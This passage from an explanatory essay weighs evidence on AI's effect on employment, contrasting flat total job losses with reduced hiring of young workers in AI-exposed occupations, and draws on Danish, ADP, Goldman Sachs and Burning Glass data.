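About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had not promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had. The latter is close to the 15% of employed AI users who reported task creation in March. Much of the new work was checking what AI produced or fitting it into the way the office worked. Chatbots also created extra work for 4% of people who had never used one. Many teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework written by AI.

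Denmark is a reasonable guide to the United States because employers in both countries can hire and fire cheaply, and workers in both took up chatbots at similar rates. The greater weakness is that the records end in December 2024, before most of the growth in AI use described earlier.

More recent American data also show no general loss of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could help to automate. Dixon also cites the Budget Lab at Yale, whose tracking of the American labour market similarly shows no general loss of jobs.

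Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that AI had slightly slowed US job growth, by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Its economist Elsie Peng combined two scores for each occupation. One measures how far AI can replace the workers, and the other, from economists at the International Monetary Fund, measures how far the work still needs human judgement or presence. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors rank high for replacement, while judges and construction managers rank high for what Peng calls augmentation.

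The 16,000 is the net of about 25,000 jobs lost to substitution and 9,000 gained through augmentation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). Peng inferred these figures from a regression rather than counting jobs, so anything else that hurt claims clerks more than judges over the same year could affect them. Goldman Sachs also thinks the true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully include jobs building data centres or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

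By June the figure had fallen to about 11,000 a month, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even 16,000 a month is only about 192,000 a year, or roughly one job in 840.

Counts of layoffs are lower still. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, an average of roughly 5,000 a month, with about 1,200 in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares these losses with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The comparison doesn't show much about what happens to the people laid off, since a graphic designer who loses a job is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site.

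### The case that effects show first in hiring

The same ADP records that show rising employment overall look very different for the youngest workers. The number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

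A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Young people's rate of leaving or losing jobs fell in both groups of occupations, and by at least as much in the exposed ones, so the gap comes from hiring. This is what one would expect if many firms, like the translation agency, were not replacing people who leave.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude, which distinguish people who have Claude do a task from people who work on it with Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where a large share of use was having Claude do the task. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with employment growth about 10 points lower. More use of Claude to work on tasks together was not associated with a clear decline.

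That result is more consistent with AI as the cause than with most other explanations, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the adjustments. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and adjustment | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026, no adjustment | −18 points |
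| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Adjusted for the share of college graduates | −9 points |
| Adjusted for both, and for working from home | −8 points |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024, no adjustment | −13 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. With all three adjustments, the estimate is −8, which is not statistically significant.

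The last two rows are a bigger problem for this case, because they cover the same years and still differ by 11 points. The American Community Survey is a large government survey, and its result is consistent with no gap. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so its figures may not hold for the whole country.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was also changing relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT. It rose about 13 points by mid-2020, then fell back to roughly its pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The end of a pandemic boom would explain a fall to that level, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

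Research on graduates supports the idea that young people are having trouble getting hired. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, measures each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates usually enter. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

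The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, by contrast, finds that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years and is still lower than it was for those who graduated after the Great Recession. But that measure leaves out graduates without jobs, so it could miss part of what the Census Bureau paper found.

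The largest estimate of missing jobs in this debate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The report attributes the shortfall mainly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

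White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for fewer than half of those 1.5 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that the old trend predicted but that were never added, and that figure would change if the trend were based on different years. The report's researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

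The evidence on job adverts relates more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is modest, and adverts are an imperfect guide to hiring because a company can post one without intending to fill the job.

### Which findings fit together

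Entry-level jobs can decline while total employment rises. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in November 2022. A 21-point gap in employment growth for young workers in those occupations therefore amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, too little to stop total employment from growing by 6%.

Both findings are also compatible with 11% or 12% of workers reporting task replacement. Most of those workers kept their jobs and found other things to do with the time. The harm may fall on people who didn't get hired, and the survey didn't include them.

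The 1.5 million missing jobs are harder to explain. The task replacement reported in March could account for all of them only if the 18 to 19 million workers had each handed over an average of about three hours of work a week, and employers had used all of that time to employ fewer people. Three hours is possible, but it is more than the roughly two hours a week that people who use AI at work say they save. The second condition contradicts the Danish evidence that workers mostly spend the saved time on other tasks.

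Goldman's estimate also leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. Even if AI had eliminated a net 16,000 jobs every month from April 2023 to October 2026, the total would be about 670,000. Without subtracting the gains, the 25,000 jobs lost to substitution each month would total about 1.05 million. AI may well be one cause of the missing jobs, but probably not the only one.

The evidence conflicts most sharply on whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people. Early-career employment has fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. These workplaces could account for at most about 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of employment.

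This could mean that something other than AI is responsible. But comparing adopters with other firms misses any effect that both share. If firms without chatbots also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, the two groups will look the same even though AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility and call it an anticipatory hiring freeze. Their data also end 18 months before the ADP data, and the American gap has widened since then.

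The findings on pay also conflict. Goldman estimates that where AI can more easily replace workers, the pay gap between people under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened, by about 3.3 points for each standard deviation of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, but they couldn't see bonuses or overtime. The study of graduates suggests another way both could be partly right. If young people who can't get an exposed job take a worse-paid one, their average earnings fall even if employers haven't changed what they pay for each job.

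There is strong evidence that AI has had little effect on total employment so far, and suggestive evidence that it has reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The timing and the link to automation point to AI as the cause, but estimates of the gap range from too small to detect to nearly a fifth.

A small effect on jobs now may grow later. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the current job market, with little hiring and few layoffs, to last another year. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. Employers can keep workers whose tasks have shrunk while business is good, then dismiss them when sales fall. If that happens with AI, some of the workers who reported task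 replacement in March could lose their jobs years after AI took over their tasks.
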